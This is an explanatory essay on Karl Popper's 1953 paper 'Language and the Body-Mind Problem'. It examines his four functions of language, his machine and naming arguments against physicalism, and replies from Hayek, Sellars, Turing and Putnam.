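# Karl Popper's "Language and the Body-Mind Problem" (1953) and the functions of language

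## The 1953 paper and the four functions of language

In the short philosophical paper *Language and the Body-Mind Problem* (1953), Karl Popper argues that no theory built only from physical causes and effects can explain how people use language to describe things and to argue about them. Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher best known for his work on scientific method. He wrote the paper in numbered paragraphs and subtitled it "A Restatement of Interactionism". It appeared on pages 101 to 107 of volume VII of the proceedings of the 11th International Congress of Philosophy. Popper had announced it in letters to the economist Friedrich Hayek, and he later reprinted it as chapter 12 of his essay collection *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962).

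The body-mind problem is the question of how thoughts, pains and intentions relate to the body. Physicalism is the view that everything is physical. Behaviourism is the view that talk about minds is just talk about behaviour, and that there are no mental states beyond it. Popper defends interactionism, the view that mental and physical states are different and act on each other. For example, a rotten tooth causes pain, and the pain causes the person to go to the dentist.

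### The station-master and the signalman

Popper illustrates the disagreement with a railway example. A station-master believes that a train is leaving and passes this on to a signalman. Popper asks whether the station-master has a belief in addition to his belief-like behaviour, whether he intends to communicate a fact about the train in addition to making the appropriate movements, and whether the signalman understands the message in addition to behaving as if he does. He also asks whether the signalman could have understood the message perfectly well but behaved, for some reason, as if he had misunderstood it.

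The last question is the hardest for a behaviourist. If understanding were the same as behaving as if one understood, it would be contradictory to say that a man understood a message but acted as though he didn't. Yet it seems that a signalman with a grudge against the railway could do exactly that. A behaviourist can reply that understanding consists of dispositions, meaning what the signalman would do in other circumstances, such as if someone offered him a reward for repeating the message, and that one afternoon's pretence leaves those dispositions intact. Popper does not discuss this reply, so his question counts against crude behaviourism but does not refute the dispositional kind.

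Popper himself answers yes to the questions, while people who answer no are physicalists or behaviourists. He thinks there is a belief as well as the behaviour, and so there is a real problem about how the two connect, much as there was for Descartes. In the 1962 reprint, the problem arises in its "classical Cartesian form", while another version of the text has "approximately Cartesian form". "Approximately" fits better, since Popper speaks only of mental states and never relies on Descartes's doctrine that the mind is a separate substance.

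Some philosophers refuse to say whether Peter has a toothache in addition to his toothache-like behaviour. They call the question meaningless because everything an observer can know about the toothache comes from watching Peter. Popper calls this the "verifiability dogma of meaning" and thinks it confuses a fact with the evidence for it. For example, footprints in a flower bed may be the only evidence of a burglar, but they are distinct from the burglar.

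### Two attempts to dissolve the problem

Popper's targets in the opening paragraphs are "language analysts", philosophers who traced the body-mind problem to a misuse of words.

Some philosophers held what Popper calls the two-language solution, the view that there are no separate bodies and minds, only a physical language and a psychological language for talking about the same facts. Popper traces the idea to neutral monism, which treats physics and psychology as two ways of constructing theories out of some neutral "given" material. If that were right, statements in either language would be abbreviated statements about this material, and could be translated into the other language. But Popper says philosophers had to give up hope of such translation long ago. Without it, the two languages deal with different kinds of facts, and the question of how those facts are related is the body-mind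 problem again.

Popper later explained, in reply to criticism from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, that he had meant this as a reductio ad absurdum. He adopts his opponents' notion of a "fact" and shows that their position then fails. That is a fair defence, but it also limits what the argument can show. Someone may hold that lightning is an electrical discharge without believing that the word "lightning" means "electrical discharge". A physicalist who identifies mental states with brain states in the same way does not claim that statements about one can be translated into statements about the other, so the argument does not refute her view.

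Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had a different diagnosis, and Popper confirmed that his own attack on "category mistakes" was aimed at Ryle. In Ryle's example, a child watches the battalions, batteries and squadrons of a division march past and asks when the division will come. The child has taken the division for one more item in the parade. According to the language analyst, people who look for mental states in addition to intelligent behaviour make a similar mistake, and their question makes no more sense than the child's.

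Popper replies with a point from logic. The formula "x is an element of x" breaks the rules of Bertrand Russell's theory of types, and Russell once believed it was meaningless in itself. But logicians can construct a type-free system in which it is well formed. So a critic who finds that a sentence makes no sense in one system has not shown that it makes no sense in every system. The critic can honestly say only, in Popper's words, "I do not see how such a formalism can be constructed".

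Popper's later note adds plainer evidence. English speakers say "Thinking of sheep always helps me to fall asleep" just as they say that taking bromide helps, using the same construction for a mental cause and a physical one. Even if mental and physical terms did belong to different categories, he would be inclined to take this as a hint, though no more than a hint, that they name different kinds of things. None of this proves that mental states exist, but it means the analyst can't dismiss the question as illegitimate. Popper still needs a positive argument, which he looks for in what people do with language.

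### Bühler's three functions and Popper's fourth

The 1953 paper starts from the work of Karl Bühler (1879–1963), a German psychologist who taught in Vienna and supervised Popper's doctoral thesis. Van Hezewijk (2023) notes in *Karl Bühler's Research Program and its Heuristics* that Popper used the thesis, in 1928, to challenge the physicalism of the Viennese philosopher Moritz Schlick with Bühler's doctrine that psychology must study experience, behaviour and the products of the mind together. Popper returned to this dispute in 1953.

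Bühler took from Plato's dialogue *Cratylus* the idea that language is a tool, in Greek an *organon*, with which one person informs another about things. A sound therefore connects the speaker, the hearer and the things. Bühler (1918) opened *Kritische Musterung der neueren Theorien des Satzes*, a survey of theories of the sentence, by declaring that human language does three things. He developed the model in his *Sprachtheorie* of 1934, which appeared in English as *Theory of Language* (Bühler, 2011).

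The blog post *The Model of Language as Organon* (2014) reproduces the passages in which Bühler defines the three functions. A sound is a symptom because it depends on the speaker, whose inner states it expresses. It is a signal because it appeals to the hearer and directs what the hearer does or feels. It is a symbol because it is coordinated with objects and states of affairs. Popper calls these the expressive, signal and descriptive functions. He dates the scheme to 1918, but Cesalli (2009), in *Zweck vs. Leistung*, finds that Bühler had already isolated the descriptive function in 1909, in a review of the philosopher Anton Marty.

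Popper also credits Bühler with being the first to discuss whether a causal theory of language is possible, and refers to a few pages of the 1934 book. In or near those pages, Bühler imagines two people in a room. One hears drumming, looks at the window and says "it's raining", and the other looks too. This could be described purely as a chain of causes, running from the rain to the speaker to the hearer and back to the rain. Bühler allowed that such a chain can occur, but he objected that speaker and hearer are "largely autonomous stations" in it, and he warned that mixing physical, causal concepts with concepts of meaning would only cause confusion.

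Popper added a fourth function to Bühler's three: the argumentative function, the use of language to give reasons for or against a view. He first set it out in "Towards a Rational Theory of Tradition", a lecture printed in 1949, where he also calls it "explanatory" and describes it as presenting and comparing arguments or explanations in connection with definite questions. A child who has only learned to name things, or someone who draws an ordinary map, describes without arguing. The two functions are also judged by different standards, since descriptions can be true or false and arguments valid or invalid. Popper's concern in 1949 was political and cultural. He thought that the "enemies of reason" wanted to return language to self-expression and stimulation, and that only a tradition of clear speaking preserved description and argument.

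A single sentence can serve all four functions. Suppose the station-master shouts to the signalman, "The train can't have left, because its last carriage is still at the platform." His cracked voice expresses his alarm. The shout also works as a signal, because the signalman takes his hand off the lever in response. The station-master is describing where the carriage is, and his description is true or false regardless of how he sounds or what the signalman does. Finally, he is arguing, since the word "because" offers the carriage's position as a reason to think the train hasn't left. The argument can be bad even if the description is true, since somebody may have uncoupled the carriage and the train may have left without it.

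### Does each function need the ones below it?

Popper claims that the four functions form a hierarchy, rising from expression through signalling and description to argument. Each function requires all those below it, so whoever argues must also describe, signal and express, but the lower functions can occur without the higher ones. He does not claim that the list is complete, and mentions prescribing and advising as further functions.

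A private diary is a difficult case for Popper's claim that describing something always involves expression and signalling too. Suppose a woman writes "Signing the lease was a mistake" and burns the page that evening without rereading it. She has described something and presumably expressed her regret, but it is unclear how the entry could be a signal if nobody receives it.

Popper writes that an argument is a signal "since it may provoke a reply". He could count the diary entry as a signal too, because it might have provoked a reaction if someone had found it. But a groan in an empty room might also have provoked a reaction if someone had been there. Almost anything expressive would then be a signal, and the lowest function could hardly ever occur alone, though Popper says it can. If a signal must provoke an actual reaction, the burned diary is a counterexample. One could reply that the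 woman is her own receiver and reacts to her words as she writes them. That is often true of diarists, but it is a fact about psychology and gives no reason why description *cannot* occur without a signal.

The 1949 version avoids this difficulty because Popper says there only that each function comes "as a rule" with the one before it. He could have kept that wording with little loss, because his case against physicalism depends much more on the hierarchy's other claim, that something can express and signal without describing or arguing.

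Bühler did not rank the functions this way. He called the three relations "largely independently variable". He described differences such as that between a lyric poem and a mathematician's chalk marks as "only phenomena of dominance", with one function in the foreground and the others still present. He remarked that appeal to the hearer, though third in his list, is the first thing a student of bees or ants will notice.

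Bühler ranked description above the other functions, though in a looser sense than Popper. Halawa (2009), in *Karl Bühler's and Ernst Cassirer's Semiotic Conceptions of Man*, quotes Bühler's 1927 book on the crisis in psychology, where he writes that animals share expression and appeal with humans but never show the third function, the representation of objects and states of affairs. Cesalli adds that Bühler regarded this function as the essential one in language. Popper could therefore find in his teacher's work the idea that description is special and distinctively human, but he added the rule that a higher function requires all the lower ones.

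### The theses

Popper then puts forward "a group of theses". He says that science and philosophy are interesting mainly for their descriptions and arguments, and that if physicalism deserves attention, it is because its defenders have good arguments. On his account, a person describes, rather than merely expressing and signalling, if he "speaks intentionally about something", and argues if he intentionally supports or attacks a view. "Intentionally" here covers both the everyday sense of doing something on purpose and what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something, as a name is about its bearer.

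Popper thinks it follows that two people's linguistic behavior could be identical while one describes and the other only expresses and stimulates. The same could be true of one person on two different days.

The paper's boldest thesis is that a purely physical, causal theory of language can explain expression and signalling but not the higher functions of description and argument. Defenders of such a theory must then either ignore the difference between lower and higher functions or claim that describing and arguing are "nothing but" special cases of expressing and signalling, a position Popper also considers self-defeating. Feser (2011) points out that Popper might have accepted a causal account of meaning like that of the American philosopher Fred Dretske as correct as far as it goes, because he allows that such an account could cover expression and signalling. Bühler, by contrast, insisted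 that all three of his basic concepts, including expression and appeal, were concepts of meaning, so he never conceded that physics could explain the lower two.

Popper states these theses before arguing for them, and the boldest does not follow from the rest. Suppose that two people behave alike but only one of them is describing something. A behaviourist cannot explain the difference, because behaviourism considers only behaviour. A physicalist can say that the difference lies in their brains, where one has a physical state that the other lacks. To rule out this answer, Popper has to show that no physical cause, inside the head or outside it, could make a person's words be about anything. He turns to machines to argue for this.

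## The thermometer and the talking machine

The simplest machine Popper considers is a thermometer on a wall. Its mercury rises when the bulb warms, so the reading expresses the instrument's own state. The reading is also a signal, because someone who sees it may put on a coat. One could even say that the thermometer describes, since a reading of 14 degrees is true or false of the room, and a self-registering thermometer records its readings in writing.

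Popper denies that the thermometer describes anything, because nobody holds it responsible for the description. People hold its maker responsible, and once they see this, he thinks, they will see that the thermometer is only an instrument for describing, like his pen. It still performs the two lower functions, expression and signalling.

The comparison with the pen is imperfect. When Popper writes "the room is cold", he believes that it is cold and chooses words to say so. The thermometer's maker fixed the scale, so he is responsible for the rule that a certain height of mercury stands for 14 degrees, but he never had an opinion about the temperature of this room and may have died before it was built. If every description needs someone to make it, a better candidate is the person who reads the scale and says "it's 14 degrees in here". Popper could accept this correction, because the thermometer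 would still be an instrument. But the maker is even further removed from the description when a machine produces whole sentences.

### A machine built to any specification

An obvious objection is that a thermometer is too simple to prove much. Popper responds by granting that engineers can build a machine to any "behaviouristic specification". His example has a lens, an analyser and a speaking apparatus. When a medium-sized object appears before the lens, the machine says "cat" or "dog", or sometimes "I don't know". The engineers can make its behaviour more human by having it speak only when asked what the object is, and occasionally reply that it is getting tired and wants to be left alone. They can also vary its responses with built-in probabilities.

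Popper thinks this machine differs from the thermometer only in complexity. A man who doesn't know how a radio works may think it is arguing, but he would learn otherwise by analysing its mechanism. A man conditioned to say "cat" when he sees a cat, with no intention of naming anything, also expresses and signals without describing. Popper admits that we might meet a very human machine whose workings we didn't understand, wonder whether it had a mind, and take care not to cause it pain. He thinks these doubts would end once we knew exactly how it was built, how to copy it and who was responsible for its design.

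The argument can be set out like this:

1. Whoever is responsible for a description is the one who describes.
2. The thermometer's maker is responsible for its description, and the thermometer is not.
3. So the thermometer does not describe, though it expresses and signals.
4. Every physical machine, however complicated, is in the same position as the thermometer.
5. So no physical machine describes and, since arguing requires describing, no physical machine argues.

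Popper's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that all machines are like the thermometer. An opponent can agree with him about thermometers and still reject that claim. Popper supports it with the radio and the conditioned man, but neither example supports it well. An argument heard on the radio comes from a person in a studio, whereas the machine with the lens says "cat" without anyone in a studio choosing the word. The conditioned man has no maker, and he fails to describe because he doesn't intend to, which has nothing to do with who designed him.

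Popper seems to use two tests, one about who is responsible for the words and one about whether the speaker intends anything by them. Both give the same result for a thermometer, but with a complicated machine the dispute is over whether it has intentions, and naming its designer doesn't settle that.

Popper's concession also means that fluent output alone cannot refute him. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and many can describe a photograph of a cat in far more detail than his machine could, but he had already granted in 1953 that a machine could behave this way. A critic has to show either that something in the way a machine produces its words makes them descriptions, or that Popper is wrong to ask for anything beyond behaviour.

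### The perfect forgery

Popper expected critics to say he was wrong to ask for more. Two clocks may look alike, they would say, although one is mechanical and the other electrical, but anyone can discover the difference by observation. If no observation could ever reveal a difference, there isn't one.

Popper answers with the example of two pound notes that are physically indistinguishable, down to the serial number. Since a bank gives each note its own number, at least one of them is presumably a forgery. A forged note is still a forgery even if the copy is perfect and no evidence of the crime survives.

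This is a good answer to the critic, because one of the notes did not come from the bank's press even if nobody can find out which. But a physicalist can accept the whole example, so Popper needs more than this. A note is genuine because the bank printed and issued it. That history consists of presses, paper and people with the authority to issue money, and the genuine note has no non-physical part that the forgery lacks. The physicalist can likewise say that two speakers who now behave alike differ in how they came to use their words, and that this difference is physical.

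A perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery, so some properties depend on a thing's origin, but it is also unclear whether describing is one of them. Popper needs it to be, while his opponent thinks describing depends on what a thing can do, just as a perfect copy of a key opens the door whoever cut it.

### Arguing with other people

Popper says that once we understand a machine, we may go on asking it questions for amusement, but we won't seriously argue with it unless we believe that it is passing arguments between people, as a telephone does. When we argue with a person, we assume that he speaks intentionally about things and seriously wants to solve a problem, as arguing requires, and so we attribute mental states to him.

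Popper thinks this solves the problem of other minds, the question of how anyone can know that other people have minds. A philosopher who tries to persuade his colleagues that they may have no minds is treating them as people with minds. He also learned from other people how to argue.

This puts the doubter in an awkward position, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Writing a letter to your brother makes little sense unless you assume he is alive, but he may have died last week. Popper partly concedes the point when he says that we "sometimes mistakenly" assume that others are arguing. On his view, anyone who argued by teleprinter with a perfect talking machine would be making this mistake.

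In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing used the problem of other minds to defend the idea that machines could think. He proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or a man thinks is to be that machine or man. People avoid endless dispute about each other, he wrote, through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most supporters of Jefferson's argument to accept the game as a test rather than doubt that other people think.

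Popper can refuse this bargain because he thinks that knowing how a machine works overrides anything its conversation suggests.

Popper offered a better argument about other minds in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), which he wrote with the neurophysiologist John Eccles. In the chapter *Materialism Criticized*, he treats the claim that other people have minds as an explanatory theory, much like the theory that there are stable material bodies, and tests it with an optical illusion. Three parallel, equally spaced lines cut a slanting line into two parts. The subject accepts a proof that the parts are equal, then is shown a second drawing and asked whether they *look* equal, and almost everyone says no. According to Popper, the most direct explanation is that people have visual experiences that differ from what they know to be true.

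This suits Popper's philosophy of science better than the 1953 argument does, since it treats the existence of other minds as a conjecture that could have failed a test. But he adds that the test works only if we take the subjects' reports seriously. A machine built to any behavioural specification would give the same reports. To deny that it has experiences, Popper would again have to appeal to how it is made.

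### If someone explained the brain

Suppose a neuroscientist knew a woman's brain as completely as an engineer knows the talking machine, and could trace every step from the light reflected by a cat to the muscles that form the word "cat". If complete knowledge of the mechanism shows that the machine merely expresses and signals, it should show the same about the woman. But she does describe the cat. So, contrary to Popper, complete knowledge of a mechanism can't show that it merely expresses and signals.

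Turing had already noticed the reaction that Popper relies on, and he extended it to brains. *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) quotes him as saying in a 1952 radio discussion that once people see cause and effect at work in the brain, they regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking. In 1948 he had written that one man might consider an object intelligent while another did not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour.

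Proudfoot concludes that, for Turing, intelligence depends partly on how observers respond, as colour does on some philosophical theories. On her reading, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in the game, and experts on AI don't count as average. Popper's ideal observer, who knows exactly how the machine works, would therefore be the wrong judge. Even someone who doubts this theory of intelligence can see the difficulty for Popper. When observers learn how the machine works and no longer sense a mind in it, this may reflect something about them rather than the machine, like the disappointment of learning how a conjuror does a trick.

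Popper would probably answer that nobody could know a person in this way. He believes that thoughts act on the body, so a purely physical account of the woman's speech would always be incomplete. Adding chance would not complete it, because he counts a machine that works "probabilistically" as still a machine. McMullin notes in a thesis on artificial intelligence that Popper also rejected the physicist Arthur Compton's attempt to use physical indeterminacy to reconcile physicalism with human freedom.

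This answer takes interactionism for granted. Someone who already believes that minds act on bodies has a reason to treat the woman and the machine differently. But physicalists think the woman's brain is itself a complicated physical machine, and the machine argument gives them no reason to think otherwise.

She can also say that a physical explanation and a mental description may both be true. McMullin discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defends taking an "intentional stance" towards some systems, including people, which means treating them as having beliefs and aims. McMullin agrees that a complete physical account would not make such descriptions false. He worries that it might make mental states causally redundant, because the physical world might go on the same without them. That is a serious problem for physicalism, but it concerns what mental states do and gives no reason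 to deny that the woman described the cat.

### Who answers for a machine that learns?

The maker's responsibility is also harder to establish when a machine learns. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) considers an argument much like Popper's, that a robot produces behaviour only in the way a phonograph record plays music, and that people who laugh at a robot's joke are really appreciating the programmer's wit.

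Putnam, an American philosopher, replies that this ignores robots that learn. He imagines one that starts out as helpless as a newborn and picks up human culture by growing up among people. If it one day makes a joke, the programmer invented a system that could produce new jokes, not the joke itself, and he may be little better than anyone else at predicting what the robot will do.

Putnam has a further objection to such arguments. Suppose people discovered that superintelligent creators had made them and had anticipated everything they would say. If being an artefact with preselected behaviour ruled out consciousness, people would not be conscious. Popper's appeal to makers would similarly imply that every description anyone had ever given belonged to the creators. Putnam doesn't conclude that robots are conscious, and he finds hardly any good arguments for that view either.

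Turing had expected machines to learn. He suggested building a "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, and predicted that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Today's language models fit this prediction fairly well. Their developers choose the training material and procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what a model writes. When a model describes a photograph wrongly, the mistake may not be in any instruction a developer wrote.

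Developers may have to answer for what a model writes, even if they did not foresee it, without being its authors. Similarly, if a dog bites the postman, its owner may have to pay even though he never told it to bite, but he did not bite the postman himself. Popper needs the developers to be the authors because he wants to say that the description is theirs. It is hard to see how it could be if they have never seen the photograph and would reject the description.

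This does not show that the model itself describes the photograph. Popper allowed for machines that nobody understands, and a developer's failure to understand a model is no better evidence of a mind than a villager's failure to understand a radio. Perhaps nobody describes anything until a reader interprets the model's sentence, as someone interprets a thermometer's reading. Popper could say this, but he would have to explain what the machine lacks without referring to its maker.

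### The thermograph and Turing's challenge

By 1977 Popper had changed his mind about the simplest case. In *Materialism and the Autonomous World 3*, a section of *The Self and Its Brain*, he distinguishes a "lower half" of the descriptive function, for describers that lack the power of abstraction needed to describe things falsely. He places bees there, with a question mark, because their dances may convey factual information. He also includes the thermograph, an instrument that records temperature on paper, because it "describes the truth unless it breaks down". He remarks that neither bees nor thermographs seem able to lie, although the maker of a thermograph may use it to misinform us.

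In 1953 Popper held that a self-registering thermometer describes no more than a pen does. He now grants that it does describe, in a limited way. This is a problem for his main thesis, repeated in the same passage, that physicalists can account for expression and signalling but not for description. Physics can explain the thermometer completely, so if the thermometer describes, physics can explain at least some description. Popper's thesis can then hold only for the upper half of description, where false descriptions are possible.

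Machines may be able to perform the higher functions of language as well. Turing distinguishes errors of functioning, in which some part fails, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine that is working properly produces a false statement. He expected errors of conclusion from any machine that generalises from past cases. For example, a naming machine that has seen many dogs and few foxes may call a fox a dog even though no part is broken. Popper could insist that the higher functions require the ability to lie, and therefore an intention to deceive. But he set out to settle whether a machine can have intentions, so he cannot assume that it can't.

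Popper discusses Turing in the 1977 book but does not mention him in the 1953 paper. In a passage that McMullin quotes, Popper says "without hesitation" that computers cannot think, despite his "unbounded respect" for Turing, who thought the opposite. He predicts that nobody will be able to build electronic computers with conscious subjective experience. As he recalls it, Turing challenged people to specify some way in which a man is superior to a computer, and said he would then build a computer that refuted the claim. Popper advises against accepting the challenge, because any sufficiently precise specification could in principle be used to program a computer. He adds that the challenge was about behaviour, not subjective experience.

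The advice is sound, and it repeats the concession of 1953. Anyone who rests human uniqueness on a particular task, such as writing a sonnet, gives engineers a definite task to build a machine for. But the advice leaves Popper with a prediction that no conversation with a computer could refute, which is awkward for a philosopher who wanted scientific theories to be testable. McMullin finds Popper's position up to this point comparable to that of the American philosopher John Searle, who argues that a computer could behave exactly like a Chinese speaker without understanding Chinese. However, Searle regards human beings as biological machines, while Popper rejects physicalism altogether.

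Even if Popper is right that computers will never be conscious, they might still be able to describe. His own thermograph describes, and he doesn't suggest it has experiences. To exclude machines from all other kinds of description, he needs an account of what a speaker does when using a word *for* something. In 1953 he turns to this right after the machine argument, with the words "But there are stronger reasons".

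## The machine that says "Mike" when it sees a cat

The stronger reasons concern a machine that says "Mike" every time it sees a ginger cat. Mike is a cat's name, so the machine seems to be a working model of naming that uses only causes and effects. Popper calls the relation between a name and the thing it names the "name-relation" and claims that no causal process can be an instance of it. This argument doesn't depend on who built the machine or who is responsible for what it says, so it avoids the main weakness of the thermometer argument.

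### From the cat to the word

Popper doesn't describe the machine's workings, but suppose it has the same parts as his cat-and-dog machine. When Mike walks in, the following happens:

1. Light from a lamp falls on Mike.
2. His fur reflects some of the light into the lens.
3. The lens throws an image onto the analyser.
4. The analyser reacts to the pattern and sends a current to the loudspeaker.
5. The loudspeaker vibrates and pushes the air.
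6. The sound "Mike" crosses the room.

People treat the cat as the start of this chain and his name as the end because they already know that the word is the cat's name. Popper calls it naive to say that the chain itself begins and ends there. Before Mike arrives, the lamp is already on and the machine is in a state of readiness, without which it would stay silent. After the word, the sound waves warm the curtains very slightly, and Mike may prick up his ears. A physicist could record every event in the room without finding anything that marks the cat as the start or the word as the end.

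It is also unclear which part of the machine's reaction is the name. Popper remarks that we might count the whole reaction, or only the last part of the sound, "Ike".

Popper adds that all this is equally true of a person who sees Mike and says "Mike", if we consider only the causes. In the machine argument, he treated people and machines differently, and complete knowledge of a woman's brain might show that she didn't describe anything either. Here he can accept that a physical account of her speech leaves out naming, just as it does for the machine. He concludes that she must be doing something that this account doesn't cover.

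According to Popper, naming involves "some kind of knowledge" that "Mike" is, by convention, the name of this cat, and "some kind of intention" to use it as a name. A conditioned reflex involves neither, however complex it is. A woman who knows the convention can also say, with no cat in sight, that Mike is at the vet's. In *Materialism Criticized*, Popper cites the linguist Noam Chomsky for the related point that people can use a descriptive statement largely independently of their situation.

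Popper calls naming "by far the simplest case" of using words to describe, and concludes that if no causal theory can explain naming, none can explain description or argument. This step needs some repair, since "it's raining" describes the weather without naming anything. But we can still ask what makes that sentence about the weather, just as we can ask what makes "Mike" about Mike. The generalisation works if Popper's point is about how words can be about things, rather than about names in particular.

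Popper's appeal to knowledge and intention is weaker. Knowing that "Mike" is the cat's name is already a state about the cat. If the woman's word is about Mike because her knowledge is, we still need to know what makes her knowledge about Mike. Popper doesn't say, and calling the knowledge non-physical wouldn't explain it. He also gives no separate argument that knowledge and intention can't be physical states with the right causes.

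### What the argument rules out

A causal chain with no natural beginning or end can still contain a definite relation between two of its links. Suppose a boot leaves a print in wet mud. Rain softened the mud earlier, and water will fill the print later, so the boot is not the physical start of the chain, nor is the print its end. But it is still that boot's print, even if no one ever takes an interest in it.

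Popper refutes the simplest causal theory, that a word names everything in the chain that produced it. The lamp is part of that chain too, but "Mike" isn't its name. A better theory would have to identify a physical relation that connects the word with the cat but not with the lamp. Popper shows only that being part of the chain isn't that relation, which leaves open whether there is one.

In a parenthesis, Popper makes the much broader claim that no causal model can realise any "abstract" relation, "even for the simplest one-one relation". A one-one relation pairs each member of one group with exactly one member of another, as when every room key in a hotel opens a different lock. The shapes of the keys and locks determine which key opens which lock, even when nobody is there. Popper might reply that someone still has to choose to consider keys, locks and turning. But someone also has to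 choose to consider the moon and the earth before saying that one orbits the other, and the orbit is still physical.

The parenthesis also undermines Popper's theory of language. He holds that physics can explain expression and signalling. But expression relates an inner state to an outward symptom, and signalling relates a stimulus to a reaction, and we pick these pairs of links out of longer causal chains too. If the need to pick out the links means that physics cannot explain naming, then physics cannot explain these two lower functions either, and Popper's intended boundary between lower and higher functions disappears. He would have done better to omit the parenthesis and say what is special about names.

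### Hayek's unfinished reply

When Popper wrote the paper, he had in mind the causal theory in Hayek's *The Sensory Order* (1952). Hayek had tried to explain how a brain made of ordinary matter could produce a world of colours and sounds. On his account, the quality of a sensation depends on the position of a nerve impulse in the whole network of connections. The brain uses this network to classify what affects it and to form a model of its surroundings, which guides action. As Oliva (2015) explains in *The Road to Servomechanisms*, Hayek drew on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought that a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns already showed purposive behaviour, and that the brain differed from it in this respect only in degree.

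Hayek sent Popper the book. Feser's *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind* quotes the two letters that followed. On 2 December 1952 Popper wrote that Hayek's theory seemed to be the sketch of a causal theory of the mind. He thought he could show that such a theory was false or, more precisely, that a causal theory of human language was impossible, though he couldn't show this for perception. He had ten days to finish a paper about it. On 19 January 1953 he told Hayek that the paper criticised the book by implication. He praised "a splendid effort" towards a theory of the mind below the level of language, but insisted that "there can be no causal or physiological theory of reason".

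Hayek began a reply called "Within Systems and About Systems". He imagined two systems, either organisms or machines, with the same structure but different recent memories. One can learn to predict the other from the way it expresses its inner state, much as it learns to predict anything else around it. Signalling is hardly more difficult, since a machine that looks for fuel when its own tank runs low could do the same when another machine sends it the information. Hayek then tried to explain description as using a symbol that evokes the same class of responses in sender and receiver. The draft breaks off partway through this explanation, before he reached argument.

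Birner (2002), in *The Mind-Body Problem and Social Evolution*, concludes that Hayek stopped because he couldn't explain the higher functions, as Popper had predicted. Hayek later said he had found the work "excruciatingly difficult" and that nobody he showed it to seemed to understand it. His failure to finish the paper is weak evidence that the task is impossible, but his plan also looks doubtful. A fire alarm sends both the person who set it off and the people who hear it towards the exit, and Popper would call that a signal, which isn't one of the higher functions.

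Hayek also argues in the draft, more ambitiously, that any causal system can explain only systems less complex than itself, so it can never fully explain itself. If the human mind were a causal system, people trying to explain it would have the same difficulties they have now. In his view, philosophers mistake these difficulties for proof that the mind isn't a causal system.

Feser replies that Hayek has picked the wrong problem. Puzzles about self-reference arise only for a system that can already refer to things, whereas Popper asks how a physical system could refer to anything at all. Feser also notes that Hayek freely uses words such as "representation", "model" and "map", which already imply that one thing is about another. Hayek had promised not to use mental terms until he had defined them causally.

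Feser is right about this. The Mike machine is far simpler than a human brain, so Hayek's limit doesn't prevent us from understanding it completely. If naming is a causal process, we should be able to describe some simple machine that names things and say what makes it do so. Hayek's limit might explain why nobody can give a full account of their own mind, but it can't explain why nobody has given a causal account of how one word names one cat.

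In 2011, Feser described the draft as unpublished. It has since appeared in Hayek's *The Sensory Order and Other Writings on the Foundations of Theoretical Psychology*, a 2017 volume of his collected works edited by Viktor Vanberg.

### Sellars and the moon

In *A Note on Popper's Argument for Dualism* (1954), Sellars accepts much of Popper's case. He agrees that nobody can define "E is about x", where E is a word or sentence, in purely causal terms. But he denies that this leads to dualism, because he thinks Popper has assumed that "E is about x" describes something, as "the moon is round" does.

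For Sellars, a statement about meaning conveys how people use one expression by giving another with the same use. Suppose a teacher says that the German word "Katze" means *cat*. On his view, she is telling her pupils to use "Katze" as they already use "cat", not reporting an invisible link between a sound and an animal. Sellars compares this with talk about obligation. If Jones says that we ought to keep our undertakings, Smith may answer "That's a fact", but it isn't the same kind of fact as the roundness of the moon. If statements of meaning don't describe, there are no separate facts about meaning missing from physics.

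In *A Note on the Body-Mind Problem*, Popper replied that he had never argued from definability. He hated the idea of doing philosophy with such arguments and offered to retract any he might have made by accident. He agreed that "E is about x" usually isn't a description, and that dualism doesn't follow from our inability to define the name-relation causally. He said his own argument was about "the possible scope of deductive physical theories", meaning what such theories can explain.

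Explaining a thing is different from defining the word for it. Physics can explain lightning without defining "lightning", so Popper could consistently say that definitions are irrelevant. But he would have to show that no physical theory could explain naming in the same way, and the Mike argument shows only that a causal chain alone doesn't explain it.

The distinction doesn't meet Sellars's objection either. If "'Mike' is the name of Mike" doesn't state a fact, then being unable to deduce it is no more a failure of physics than being unable to deduce that we ought to keep our promises. Popper most needed to defend the claim that such statements describe, but he agreed that they usually don't.

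Popper had a better answer available. He makes an exception for someone who is asked what his last lecture was about and says that it was about probability, which Popper counts as a description. "She was talking about Mike" seems to be a description too, since it can be true or false and it tells us what she did. Sellars would have to explain what makes it true without appealing to aboutness. He could point to how she uses the word, for instance when she calls the cat in for dinner, but then the dispute is about whether a physical theory can explain that use, which neither man's note settles.

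### Can causes single out the cat?

Since the 1970s, philosophers have developed causal theories that add something to the bare chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes several problems for them, and two apply directly to Popper's machine. The distality problem, which Popper raises himself, is to explain why "Mike" names the cat and not the image in the lens or some other link in the chain. The disjunction problem is how to tell whether the machine has made a mistake. It responds to any ginger cat, so the neighbour's ginger cat would also set it off. It could then have called the wrong cat "Mike", or "Mike" could just mean "ginger cat", in which case it has made no mistake. Popper doesn't raise this second problem, but it matters to him because he thinks descriptions can be false.

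Fred Dretske's answer relies on learning. Suppose a trainer shows the machine many cats and corrects it until it says "Mike" only for Mike. Its inner state then acquires the function of registering Mike. If the neighbour's cat later triggers that state, the machine makes a mistake, because the state isn't performing the function that training gave it. This also answers Popper's question about the lens, since the state's function is to register the cat and not the image.

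Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of cognitive science, objected that this depends on when training stops. If the neighbour's cat would also have set the machine off on the last day of training, we could equally say that the machine had learned to use "Mike" for either cat. If we reply that the trainer meant it to learn the name of only one cat, we are relying on the trainer's intention, and Popper had said all along that naming needs an intention.

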